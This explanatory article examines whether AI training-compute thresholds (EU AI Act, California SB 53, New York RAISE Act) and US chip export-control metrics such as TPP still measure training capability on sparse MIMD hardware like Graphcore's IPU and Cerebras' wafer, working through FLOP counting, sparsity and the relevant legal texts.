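# Do compute thresholds and chip tracking still measure training capability on sparse MIMD hardware?

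## Dense-matrix chips, sparse networks and MIMD processors

Compute thresholds, export controls on chips and chip-tracking schemes regulate artificial intelligence by measuring what goes into it. A compute threshold is a number of arithmetic operations above which a training run places legal duties on its developer. Export controls rate a chip by the arithmetic it can perform each second, and tracking schemes count chips and record where they are. The common unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a multiplication or addition. FLOP/s is the number of FLOPs a chip performs each second.

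Regulators designed compute thresholds and chip tracking with GPUs in mind. GPUs multiply large tables of numbers and process every entry, including zeros. Some other processors can skip the zeros. Whether the measures still track training capability on those processors depends on how training translates into arithmetic and how the chip handles zeros.

### Six operations per parameter per token

Each layer of a neural network multiplies a list of numbers (the activations) by a table of learned numbers (the weights, or parameters), does a small amount of further computation and passes the result on. A language model does this for every token, which is a word or piece of a word. Multiplying the list by the table takes one multiplication and one addition per weight, so running one token forward through the network takes about 2 FLOP per parameter.

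Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how the error at the output would change if each weight changed a little. How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of an online textbook, has the derivation. Let $A$ be the activations, with $N$ rows (one per token) and $P$ columns, and let $B$ be a weight matrix with $P$ rows and $M$ columns. The forward product $C = AB$ costs $2NPM$ FLOP. With $L$ for the error, the backward pass needs two more products:

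$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial B} = A^T \frac{\partial L}{\partial C}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial A} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial C} B^T$$

The left-hand one gives the correction to the weights. The right-hand one gives the signal that the layer below needs for its own corrections. Each costs another $2NPM$, which makes $6NPM$ in all, and since $PM$ is the number of weights and $N$ the number of tokens,

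$$\text{training compute} \approx 6 \times \text{parameters} \times \text{tokens}.$$

Training a model of 10 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens therefore takes about $6 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP. This method of estimating compute comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) and is still in everyday use. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) applies it to a family of dense models. Its stated reasons are that every parameter outside the embeddings is active for every token and that dense matrix multiplications account for most of the compute.

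The rule is approximate even for dense models, though its errors are small next to the factor that zeros can introduce. A parameter count misses part of the work of attention, the step in which a model compares each token with others in the text, because that step multiplies activations by activations. *How To Scale Your Model* puts the size of this work relative to the rest at $T/8D$, where $T$ is the length of the text in tokens and $D$ is the width of the model. At a width of about 8,000, attention therefore exceeds the rest only beyond about 64,000 tokens. For models of the GPT-3 generation, it was usually under 10% of the total, according to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). The 2-to-1 ratio of backward to forward work also has exceptions. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI computing, gives 1 to 1 for a network's first layer, which has no earlier layer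 to pass error signals back to, and 3 to 1 for most layers when batches are small. Developers short of memory also often discard intermediate results and recompute them, which adds a second forward pass. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021) counts that pass, which raises the rule's factor from 6 to 8.

One can also calculate the total from the hardware. EleutherAI, a research group that builds open language models, multiplies the number of GPUs by the FLOP/s each one delivers in practice and by the length of the run in seconds. Chips fall short of their rated speed in real runs, and the share they achieve is called utilisation. A chip rated at 1,000 trillion FLOP/s that delivers 400 trillion has a utilisation of 40%.

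### How dense hardware multiplies

Fetching numbers from memory tends to limit a chip's speed before arithmetic does. SRAM is fast memory on the processor, but it is small and expensive per bit. DRAM sits on separate chips and is larger and slower. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is DRAM stacked beside the processor, and most AI accelerators keep a model's weights there. Dense matrix multiplication suits these chips because it reuses the numbers it fetches. Multiplying two $n \times n$ matrices takes about $2n^3$ FLOP but involves only $3n^2$ numbers, counting the result. A worked problem in How To Scale Your Model's *How to Think About TPUs* shows how much reuse a chip needs. On one version of the TPU, Google's AI chip, a layer has to process about 270 tokens at a time before arithmetic becomes the bottleneck if the weights come from HBM. If they come from on-chip memory, it needs only about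 11 (nearer 20 in practice).

GPUs do their arithmetic in SIMD (single instruction, multiple data) units, where many circuits carry out the same instruction together on different numbers. *MakoXC* (2026) explains that Nvidia GPUs execute threads in "warps" of 32, which move in lock-step. These GPUs also contain Tensor Cores, which supply most of the speed and multiply whole matrix tiles of fixed dimensions at once.

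The TPU goes further in the same direction. Its core is a systolic array, a grid of 128 by 128 multiply-and-add cells (256 by 256 in newer versions). The weights are loaded into the grid and stay there, the activations enter from one edge, and partial sums pass from cell to cell until the result leaves at the far side. According to SemiAnalysis' *Matrix Multiply Unit*, the 128 by 128 grid performs 16,384 multiply-adds per clock cycle, but only if every cell has real work. A cell that holds a zero multiplies by it like any other number. A single small control core directs four such arrays and 2,048 other arithmetic units. *How To Scale Your Model* describes this design as efficient but limiting for work whose steps depend on the data.

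### A product by hand

Take a small layer with four inputs and four outputs, in which 12 of the 16 weights are zero:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 & 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 5 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad x = \begin{pmatrix} 3 \\ 1 \\ 2 \\ 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

Dense hardware multiplies every entry in every row, including the zeros. The top row gives $2 \times 3 + 0 \times 1 + 0 \times 2 + 1 \times 4 = 10$, and the others give 6, 0 and 5. That takes 16 multiplications and 16 additions (each product is added to a running total that starts at zero), or 32 FLOP. Skipping the zeros leaves four products, $2 \times 3$, $1 \times 4$, $3 \times 2$ and $5 \times 1$, so the same answer takes 8 FLOP. The executed compute is then 8 FLOP, and the dense-equivalent compute, which is what the product would take with no skipping, is 32 FLOP.

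A program also needs the positions of the nonzeros. A common format stores the four values, the column of each (1, 4, 3, 2) and the number of values in each row (2, 1, 0, 1). That makes 12 numbers instead of 16, so storage falls by only a quarter while arithmetic falls fourfold, though positions usually need fewer bits than values do. The program now reads the entries of $x$ in the order 1, 4, 3, 2, which it can get only from the column list. *Acceleration of Sparse and Irregular Workloads through Energy-Efficient Stream Extensions* (2026) classes this kind of access as irregular, meaning that it depends on the data and no simple formula generates it ahead of time.

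GPUs lose most of this saving. Finkbeiner, Gmeinder and colleagues (2023) point out in *Harnessing Manycore Processors with Distributed Memory for Accelerated Training* that an Nvidia GPU reads at least 128 bytes at a time, enough for 32 numbers of 32 bits each. If the program needs only one of those numbers, the rest of the read is wasted. The threads of a warp also run in lock-step, so if each thread takes one row of $W$, the thread with the empty third row sits idle until the thread with two values finishes. Tensor Cores can skip a tile only if every value in it is zero, which rarely happens by chance. With 90% of the weights zero at random, about 3% of 8-by-4 tiles are empty, and the far larger tiles that GPUs often use are even less likely to be.

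A program can bypass the Tensor Cores and use the GPU's ordinary arithmetic units, which do not work in tiles. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) report in the OpenAI paper *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* that these units reach roughly 60 trillion FLOP/s on Nvidia's H100, against 989 trillion for the Tensor Cores. A program therefore has to skip about 94% of the arithmetic to match the Tensor Cores' speed, even if everything else is perfectly efficient. In their tests, switching was worthwhile only when fewer than 1% of the weights were nonzero.

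### Which numbers are zero

"Sparse" covers several things that have little in common from a chip's side.

The example has weight sparsity, meaning that some of the learned parameters are zero. In the sparsest models from Gao and colleagues, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Their sparsity is unstructured, because the zeros may fall anywhere. Structured sparsity confines the zeros to a regular pattern, such as whole blocks of 16 by 16, so that the hardware can predict where they are. *PopSparse* (Li, Orr and colleagues, 2023) reports that structured networks are usually somewhat less accurate than unstructured ones.

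Nvidia's GPUs directly support one narrow family of sparsity patterns. The best known is 2:4, in which at least two of every four consecutive weights are zero. The chip stores the other two, each with a 2-bit index that it uses to select the matching activations. *RT-Lynx* (2026) says this ideally doubles throughput, and notes that arbitrary patterns get no such support. Training is still awkward because, as *Compression Trinity* (2026) explains, the zeros must lie along the dimension over which the hardware sums, and the backward pass uses the transposed matrix, which swaps rows and columns. If every row of a 4-by-4 block keeps only its first two entries, each row follows the 2:4 rule, but the first two columns contain no zeros, so the transposed matrix breaks it.

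In activation sparsity, the zeros are in $x$. If $x$ were $(3, 0, 0, 4)$, the second and third columns of $W$ would contribute nothing to the result, even if all their weights were nonzero. Because $W$ also contains zeros, only $2 \times 3$ and $1 \times 4$ would remain. The positions of the zeros in $x$ change with every input, so no compiler can schedule around them in advance.

Spiking neural networks, which imitate the way biological neurons fire, are the extreme case. Each neuron adds up its input over a series of time steps, leaks some of it away, and emits a 1 when the total crosses a threshold and a 0 otherwise. Because these outputs are ones and zeros, the next layer can skip multiplication and just sum the weight columns for the neurons that fired. This reduces the forward pass to one operation per weight in use, though the network repeats it at each time step. Training by gradients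 would stall because the threshold has no useful slope, so Finkbeiner and colleagues follow the usual practice of replacing it with a smooth curve during the backward pass.

Gao and colleagues class mixture-of-experts models as weight-dense, although people often call them sparse. Each layer of such a model has many alternative blocks and sends each token through only a few of them, typically two, but almost all the weights inside each block are nonzero. GPUs run the blocks as ordinary dense products. The 6-operations rule still applies if you count only the parameters active for a given token.

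For weight sparsity, simply multiplying the rule by the share of nonzero weights, $d$, doesn't always work. The forward product and the gradient for the inputs both use the sparse matrix, so each takes $2d$ operations per parameter per token. The gradient for the weights is a product of two dense matrices. If the pattern of zeros stays fixed for a while, only the nonzero positions of that gradient are needed, and the total is $6d$. The sparse training library published by Graphcore, a British chip company, works this way, and its design suits methods that change the pattern about once every 100 steps. But Gao and colleagues choose which weights to keep at every step, which requires the whole gradient, so their total is $4d + 2$. At $d = 0.01$ that is 2.04 operations instead of 6, a saving of two thirds rather than the 99% that multiplying by $d$ would give. They think approximations could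 reduce the last term.

Utilisation also depends on which compute is counted. A chip rated at 100 trillion FLOP/s that executes 50 trillion FLOP/s on a network in which a quarter of the weights are nonzero has a utilisation of 50% by executed compute and 200% by dense-equivalent compute.

### Many cores with their own memory

In a MIMD (multiple instruction, multiple data) processor, many cores each run their own instructions on their own data. If the processor has distributed memory, each core also has its own local SRAM, and the cores exchange data by messages. Finkbeiner and colleagues, some of whom work at Graphcore, argue that the dominance of GPUs has held back sparse and recurrent networks, and that processors of this type suit these networks much better.

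Their machine was Graphcore's IPU, which has 1,472 cores, or "tiles", each with about 625 KB of SRAM, or about 900 MB in total. A tile can read 8 bytes at full speed, while an Nvidia GPU reads at least 128, so scattered memory access wastes far less bandwidth on the IPU. The tiles repeat a cycle in which each computes on the data in its own memory, all of them synchronise, and then they exchange results.

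The small product above could be split between two tiles by giving one the top two rows of $W$ and the other the bottom two. The first tile would then have three nonzeros and the second only one, so the second would have to wait for the first. Splitting by columns gives each tile two nonzeros, but the tiles then have to exchange and add partial sums of 6 and 4 to get the 10. Li and colleagues, all at Graphcore, describe both problems at full scale. When the pattern of zeros is known before the program runs, the compiler can place the splits so that every tile gets a similar share of the nonzeros. When the pattern changes during the run, each tile has a fixed-size bucket for nonzero values and their positions, and values that do not fit go into other tiles' buckets. The tiles then pass the buckets round, computing after each exchange, until every value has reached the tile with the matching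 inputs. In the worst case in Graphcore's documentation, all the nonzeros belong to one partition, so one tile does all the arithmetic and the number of rounds can approach the number of tiles.

The IPU's other constraint is that the size of every array must be fixed at compile time. Finkbeiner and colleagues met this requirement by capping the number of spikes per layer and dropping any excess at random.

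Cerebras, an American company, builds each processor from a whole silicon wafer. Its current WSE-3 has 900,000 cores with 48 KB of SRAM each, or 44 GB in total, and according to *Stencil Computations on Cerebras Wafer-Scale Engine* (2026), a core sends 32-bit messages only to its four immediate neighbours in a grid. *TensorFlow as a DSL for stencil-based computation* (2022), which covers an earlier generation, classes the wafer as MIMD and contrasts it with the lock-step execution of a GPU. The wafer is a dataflow machine, meaning that the arrival of data triggers computation. In a simplified picture of the small product, the cores hold the activations while the weights stream in from an external memory. Only the four nonzero weights are sent, and each triggers one multiply-add where it arrives. *Benchmarking the Performance of Large Language Models* (2024) describes the wafer's handling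 of unstructured zeros in similar terms.

Software has lagged behind the hardware. *Exploring Sparse Matrix Multiplication Kernels on the Cerebras CS-3* (2026) reports that the standard PyTorch route still stores a sparse matrix in dense form, with a mask that identifies the zeros. The researchers wrote their own low-level code instead.

Limited memory capacity is probably the biggest drawback of these designs. At 2 bytes per weight, the IPU's SRAM holds about 450 million parameters and the wafer's about 22 billion, with no room left for activations, gradients or optimiser state. A single current GPU package can carry 288 GB of HBM, 6.5 times the SRAM of the entire wafer, as Xie, Nanos and Kan (2026) point out in *Cerebras — Faster Tokens Please*, written for the research firm SemiAnalysis. They do not expect the gap to close by itself, because SRAM cells have almost stopped shrinking. The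 wafer's SRAM grew from 18 GB to 40 GB between its first two generations, but only to 44 GB in the third. Cerebras attaches external memory, up to 1.2 petabytes according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), but Xie and colleagues put the connection off the wafer at 150 GB/s, compared with 21 million GB/s within it. They consider it hopeless to move large weight matrices across that link when serving users. The slow link is less of a problem for training, because each transfer of the weights can be used for a very large batch of tokens.

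Sparsity makes the communication problem worse on any machine, because it leaves fewer arithmetic operations for each number moved. Uneven load also occurs in real experiments. Finkbeiner and colleagues saw smaller gains on a dataset that needed a much larger input layer, and they attributed this to how they had spread the work over the tiles.

Gao and colleagues doubt that any hardware can make unstructured weight sparsity worthwhile. They argue that moving each weight individually to its own arithmetic circuit requires wiring that takes up space, so a chip for sparse work will always fit less arithmetic into a given area than a systolic array. This seems right, but it only concerns operations per square millimetre. A chip with a tenth of the arithmetic per unit of area still outperforms a systolic array of the same size if it can skip 99% of the work and keep its cores busy. Local SRAM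 also shortens the path from weight to circuit, though the activations then have further to travel. How these effects balance in practice has to be measured.

Sparsity and MIMD are separate properties, and machines combine them in different ways. GPUs exploit the 2-in-4 sparsity pattern and routinely run mixture-of-experts models. They are not purely SIMD either. *How to Think About GPUs for LLM Scaling* (2026) counts 528 independent SIMD units on an H100, more than a third of the IPU's tile count. Conversely, each Cerebras core has SIMD instructions, and every IPU tile contains a unit for multiplying small dense blocks. That unit doesn't help with scattered zeros, which is one reason unstructured sparsity sometimes ran slower than dense arithmetic on the IPU in tests by Li and colleagues. They found the IPU about level with Nvidia's A100, the GPU generation before the H100, on large dense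 matrix products at 16-bit precision. Training a dense network takes 6 operations per parameter per token on either machine.

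## What training-compute thresholds and export controls count

The AI model laws in force in December 2026 count the operations a developer has used, while export controls mostly rate chips by the top speed they could reach.

### The European threshold

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 places its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on developers whose models carry "systemic risk". These developers must test the model, assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and guard the model against theft. A model carries systemic risk under Article 51 if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. No instrument measures this directly, so a model is presumed to qualify under Article 51(2) if the cumulative compute used for its training exceeds $10^{25}$ floating-point operations.

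A developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on criteria in Annex XIII of the Act that include the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, benchmark results and the number of users. The annex also accepts cost, training time or energy use in place of a count of operations. The Commission could therefore designate an unusually efficient model trained with $10^{24}$ operations, but it would probably have to find the model first, because in practice the count prompts developers to notify it. They must do so within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that the model will cross it. Article 51(3) provides for changes to the threshold as algorithms improve or hardware becomes more efficient.

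Article 3(67) defines a floating-point operation as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers". Computers store these numbers as digits and an exponent, as in scientific notation. Taken literally, "assignment" would include copying a number from one place to another, which computers do constantly, but nobody seems to count that way. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines offer developers two methods of estimating training compute, and both cover only arithmetic.

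One method starts from the hardware:

$$C = N \times L \times H \times U$$

Here $N$ is the number of chips, $L$ is how long they run in seconds, $H$ is the peak FLOP/s of each chip and $U$ is the average utilisation. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 H100s for 30 days, or 2.59 million seconds, at 40% of their peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s. The total is

$$10{,}000 \times 2.59 \times 10^{6} \times 9.89 \times 10^{14} \times 0.4 \approx 1.02 \times 10^{25},$$

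which is just over the European line.

The other method counts the operations that the model's architecture requires. For ordinary transformers, the architecture behind most language models, the guidelines accept the rule of 6 operations per parameter per token. By that rule, a model with 100 billion parameters would cross the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens.

For a dense network on dense-matrix hardware, both methods should give about the same answer. The guidelines call for an estimate the developer believes is accurate to within 30%. On a sparse run, the methods can differ by far more than 30%, because the hardware-based method can give the executed compute and the architecture-based method can give the dense-equivalent compute.

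The word "cumulative" extends the count beyond the main training run. Under Recital 111 of the Act, the count includes all activities meant to improve the model before release, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. Under the guidelines, developers should also estimate the compute before the main run begins. Utilisation can only be forecast at that stage, so the architecture-based method is easier to apply.

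The guidelines contain two more thresholds. A model that can generate text, speech, images or video normally counts as general-purpose if its training used more than $10^{23}$ FLOP. A company that modifies someone else's model normally takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. All of these thresholds depend on counting FLOP, so a method that undercounts operations would affect each of them.

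### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than $10^{26}$ "integer or floating-point operations". The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. At the utilisation assumed above, 10,000 H100s would need almost ten months to reach this threshold.

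Developers of such models must publish certain information about them and report critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million, counting affiliates, must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk. Even a large company can stay outside the law by keeping its training compute at or below $10^{26}$ operations.

California's threshold is stricter in form than Europe's because it is part of the definition of a frontier model. A developer cannot exempt a model above the threshold by arguing that it is harmless, and state officials cannot designate a model below it, such as one that used $9 \times 10^{25}$ operations. The California Department of Technology must recommend by January 1, 2027, and every year after, whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer.

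New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on January 1, 2027. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 used the broadest wording of the three, "computational operations (e.g., integer or floating-point operations)". It set the threshold at $10^{26}$ operations and also required a compute cost above $100 million. A separate clause covered models made by distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. Hochul's amendments brought the act close to California's by keeping the $10^{26}$ threshold and replacing the cost test with a $500 million revenue test.

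The difference between "floating-point" and "integer or floating-point" has had little practical effect so far, because developers train large models almost entirely in floating-point formats. It could matter more on unusual hardware such as Intel's Loihi, a research chip for spiking networks that does its arithmetic in integers. Under a literal reading of the European rule, work done entirely on such a chip would not count, however capable the resulting model. The Commission could still designate the model on other evidence. California's wording and New York's original phrase would both cover the work.

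None of the three laws adjusts for precision. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers counts as one operation, just like multiplying two 32-bit numbers. An H100 performs 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so a developer who switches from 16-bit to 8-bit can halve the chip time without changing the count. The state laws also give no method for estimating the count, and they do not specify whether a combined multiply-and-add is one operation or two, although engineers conventionally count two.

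### Two US thresholds that have lapsed

President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 made the $10^{26}$ figure prominent. It required developers to report to the government on models trained with more than $10^{26}$ "integer or floating-point operations", a phrase California later used. The threshold was $10^{23}$ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025.

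The order also covered computing clusters with a theoretical maximum of $10^{20}$ operations per second for AI training, if the machines shared one data centre and had network links faster than 100 gigabits per second. It did not specify the numerical precision or how to count operations on zeros, so the number of H100s needed to reach the threshold varies by a factor of four. It is about 101,000 at 16-bit precision, about 51,000 at 8 bits, and about 25,000 using Nvidia's highest advertised 8-bit figure, which assumes that the chip skips zeros in the 2:4 pattern.

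A second threshold appeared in export controls in January 2025, when the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers those controls for the Commerce Department, issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The framework added ECCN 4E091, a control on the unpublished weights of certain advanced models trained with at least $10^{26}$ computational operations. (An ECCN, or Export Control Classification Number, identifies an entry on the US list of controlled goods and technology.) The bureau announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework. In November 2026 it formally rescinded most of it, including 4E091, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. The remaining export controls cover hardware and its use, and set no threshold for the operations used to train a model.

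### How export controls rate a chip

ECCN 3A090 covers advanced computing chips, and ECCN 4A090 covers computers that contain them. Much of the present form of 3A090 dates from a rule by the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023), which replaced the criteria of a year earlier, partly to simplify the calculations. The main measure is total processing performance, or TPP:

$$\text{TPP} = 2 \times \text{MacTOPS} \times \text{bit length}$$

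MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-accumulate steps per second, in trillions. Each step is one multiplication and one addition, so the TOPS or TFLOPS figure on a chip's datasheet is normally twice its MacTOPS. The bit length is that of the larger input to the multiplication.

An exporter rates each processing unit on the chip and adds the results:

$$\text{TPP} = \text{TPP}_1 + \text{TPP}_2 + \dots + \text{TPP}_n$$

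TPP does not depend on how a chip's units receive their instructions, so a thousand independent cores and a few large matrix units get the same rating if their peak arithmetic is the same. If a chip supports several number formats that give different results, the highest TPP applies. The calculation uses the theoretical maximum speed, without adjusting for utilisation, and the rule takes that maximum to be the highest value the manufacturer claims in a manual or brochure.

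Multiplying by the bit length removes most of the advantage of low precision. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits has a TPP of 4,800, and so does one that performs 600 trillion at 8 bits. Under a training-compute threshold, the 8-bit chip would count as twice as fast.

The technical notes to 3A090 define the TPP of a chip that can process both sparse and dense matrices as its value for dense matrices. A chip with a dense speed of 100 trillion operations per second at 16 bits has a TPP of 1,600. If it could skip 90% of the arithmetic in a sparse network without any loss of speed, it would finish the work as fast as a dense chip with a TPP of 16,000, but its legal rating would still be 1,600.

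The rule makes sense for GPUs. Nvidia advertises speeds for 2:4 sparsity that are double the dense ones, but developers rarely get that doubling in training. Different manufacturers can also state dense speeds in the same way, whereas a sparse speed depends on how many zeros the manufacturer assumes. However, TPP doesn't measure how well a chip exploits zeros. The note literally covers only chips that handle both dense and sparse matrices, so it is unclear whether it applies to a chip that could process only sparse ones. That gap probably matters little, since a processor that can multiply scattered nonzeros can normally multiply a full matrix too.

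### Performance density and the current cut-offs

A buyer could try to avoid a limit on TPP by buying many small chips instead of a few large ones. The 2023 rule therefore added a second measure:

$$\text{performance density} = \frac{\text{TPP}}{\text{applicable die area in mm}^2}$$

The applicable area is the total area of all logic dies made with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional designs used in modern manufacturing. It includes memory cells on those dies but not separate HBM stacks.

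The two measures together give the following cut-offs.

| Paragraph of ECCN 3A090 | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| a.1 | 4,800 or more | any |
| a.2 | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| b.1 | at least 2,400 but below 4,800 | at least 1.6 but below 5.92 |
| b.2 | 1,600 or more | at least 3.2 but below 5.92 |

A chip with a TPP of 2,000 and a die of 300 square millimetres has a performance density of 6.7, so it falls under a.2. If the same chip had a die of 800 square millimetres, its density would be 2.5 and it would fall outside every row. A chip with a TPP of 3,000 and a die of 1,000 square millimetres has a density of 3.0 and falls under b.1. Below a TPP of 1,600, density makes no difference. Paragraph b generally brings lighter treatment than paragraph a, including an exception that lets exporters ship some chips after notifying the bureau. Paragraph 3A090.c controls HBM as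 a separate product.

Whether the entry applies also depends on the intended market. Chips with a TPP below 4,800 are exempt if their maker neither designed nor marketed them for data centres, so two chips with identical arithmetic can differ in legal status. Above 4,800, the entry applies even to gaming cards, though exceptions to the licence requirement may be available.

Foundries, which manufacture chips to other companies' designs, may not know what a customer's chip is for. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) therefore presumes that a logic chip made with an advanced process is a 3A090.a chip for data centres unless the companies handling it can show otherwise. One way to show this was to estimate, from the die area and the density of the process, that the packaged chip had fewer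 than 30 billion transistors. According to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule narrowed the ways to rebut the presumption for designers in certain countries or with parent companies there. For those designers, a low TPP on paper may no longer be enough to get a chip made without a licence.

### Rating the H100

Nvidia's H100 shows how the formula works on a familiar chip. In its fastest version, the dense speed is 989 trillion FLOP/s at 16 bits, or about 494.5 trillion multiply-accumulate steps per second:

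$$\text{TPP} = 2 \times 494.5 \times 16 \approx 15{,}800$$

At 8 bits the dense speed is 1,979 trillion FLOP/s, and $1{,}979 \times 8$ gives the same result. If the rule had used Nvidia's figures for 2:4 sparsity, the rating would have been about 31,700.

With a die of 814 square millimetres, the H100 has a performance density of about 19.4. Its total processing performance is more than three times the 4,800 threshold, so it would be controlled regardless of its density.

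Almost all of this rating comes from the Tensor Cores. Programs that skip scattered zeros use the ordinary arithmetic units, which peak at 67 trillion FLOP/s at 32 bits. That alone would give a TPP of about 2,100, so the dense rating overstates what the chip can do on such work. For the example chip that skips 90% of its arithmetic, the dense rating is instead too low.

### The January 2026 rule for China

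Until January 2026, the bureau reviewed applications to export 3A090 data-centre chips to China under a presumption of denial. The rule published in the Federal Register (2026) on January 15 replaced this with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total DRAM bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. The policy covers exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. Exporters still need a licence, and the presumption of denial still applies to chips at or above either limit.

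The rule names two chips that qualify, Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. The H200 has the same peak arithmetic as the H100, and so the same TPP, but its memory bandwidth is 4,800 GB/s, compared with the H100's 3,350. The MI325X is close to both ceilings, with a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000 GB/s. Nvidia's newer B200 exceeds both, with a TPP of about 36,000 and a bandwidth of about 8,000 GB/s.

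TPP does not measure memory bandwidth. The H100 and H200 have the same TPP, but the H200 can fetch weights from memory more than 40% faster, which is an advantage whenever memory bandwidth is the bottleneck.

Total DRAM bandwidth covers only the rate at which data moves between the chip and DRAM, whether the DRAM is in the same package, as with HBM, or outside it. The Federal Register text requires exporters to count all DRAM traffic as either DRAM bandwidth or interconnect bandwidth, and traffic to remote DRAM that is already in the interconnect figure is not counted again. Traffic between a core and its own SRAM is in neither figure, which matters for processors that keep most of their working data there. Exporters must report interconnect bandwidth, the capacity of DRAM in the package and peak power consumption, but none of these has a ceiling.

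Exporters must also meet conditions on supply, security and end use. A product's total exports to China and Macau, measured in TPP, may not exceed half of what the seller has shipped to customers in the United States. Because this limit compares sales of a single product, it is in effect a limit on the number of chips. Before each shipment, an independent laboratory in the United States must confirm the specifications in the application, which it may do by testing a sample. The laboratory checks TPP, which measures dense performance, so the procedure does not require a test on a sparse network.

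### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Export controls traditionally applied to the physical chip. The law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces the earlier position of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to a January 2009 advisory opinion, which concluded that selling computing capacity over a network was not an export of the hardware. A Chinese company could therefore rent, in a third country, chips that it could not have bought. The bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since November 19, restricts this practice.

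The new rule requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer controlled chips when the supplier knows that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" compute to certain companies. It covers companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China. Compute is significant above 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. The bureau reviews applications case by case and exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media companies. Data centres that were already providing this much compute have 90 days to obtain a licence to continue.

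Aggregate TPP is a sum. The version of the export regulations that CustomsMobile reproduced in August 2026 tells licence applicants to add up the TPP of each integrated circuit. With H100s, the threshold works out at

$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{15{,}832} \approx 758 \text{ chips}.$$

The figure of 15,832 comes from the 8-bit speed on the datasheet. A provider cannot avoid the threshold by spreading the chips over several buildings. Morrison Foerster explains that the total also includes chips in "linked data centers", meaning facilities whose network lets them share resources and balance work as one. A later change of use can also trigger the licence requirement, so a data centre that bought its chips for European customers may need a licence before renting them to a Chinese customer.

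This measure does not include time, so a customer with access to 800 H100s for a week exceeds the threshold, while one with access to 700 for three years stays below it. The number of operations the threshold allows therefore depends on the length of the rental. At 16-bit precision, 12,000,000 TPP is a peak of $7.5 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP/s. At 40% utilisation, a cluster at the threshold performs about $2.3 \times 10^{24}$ operations in 90 days. It would take nearly 13 months to reach Europe's $10^{25}$ and more than ten years to reach California's $10^{26}$.

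For dense training, the bureau has set its limit well below the hardware used in a frontier run. This fits its stated aim, which covers both training and running advanced models. It also leaves a margin for error, because hardware rated just below the limit would still need a long time to reach $10^{26}$, even if it got several times more training from the same rating.

More fundamentally, the rule covers only items in 3A090 and 4A090, except HBM sold separately, and related entries for products that meet the same performance criteria. Processors whose TPP or performance density is too low for those entries do not become controlled when a data centre installs thousands of them. Each chip's dense-matrix rating therefore determines whether the aggregate measure applies to the machine.

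### The measures side by side

| Rule | Line | What it counts | Basis of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | more than $10^{25}$ | operations done in training | floating-point operations, at any precision |
| California's SB 53 | more than $10^{26}$ | operations done in training | integer or floating-point operations, at any precision |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | more than $10^{26}$ | operations done in training | "computational operations" in the bill of June 2025 |
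| ECCN 3A090, TPP | 4,800, or from 1,600 with sufficient density | rated speed of one chip | peak dense arithmetic × bit length |
| ECCN 3A090, performance density | 5.92, with lower bands from 3.2 and 1.6 | rated speed per unit of area | TPP ÷ area of advanced logic dies |
| January 2026 rule for China, TPP | below 21,000 for case-by-case review | rated speed of one chip | peak dense arithmetic × bit length |
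| January 2026 rule for China, memory | below 6,500 GB/s for case-by-case review | memory bandwidth of one chip | traffic to and from DRAM, without on-chip SRAM |
| November 2026 rule on remote access | more than 12,000,000 | aggregate rating of the chips provided | sum of the chips' TPP, with no limit on time |

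## Three views on whether the measures survive

Researchers were arguing about compute thresholds before they considered sparse hardware, and they have written more about thresholds than about chip ratings. Some now think compute counts no longer measure training capability on the new machines. Others think compute is still good enough for picking out models that deserve a closer look. A third group thinks compute was a poor trigger even on GPUs, so the change of hardware matters less than it seems to.

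### The measures will mislead

Kashif, Hameed and Iqbal (2026) argue in *Governance at the Edge of Architecture* that compute thresholds are "inapplicable" to neuromorphic chips, which borrow their design from the brain and typically run spiking networks. Thresholds rest on the assumption that more FLOP means more capability and therefore more risk. But a neuromorphic chip computes only when a relevant event such as a spike occurs, so a task may need very few floating-point operations. They conclude that regulators who rely on thresholds may overlook powerful systems entirely, and they expect that export controls could miss the chips as well.

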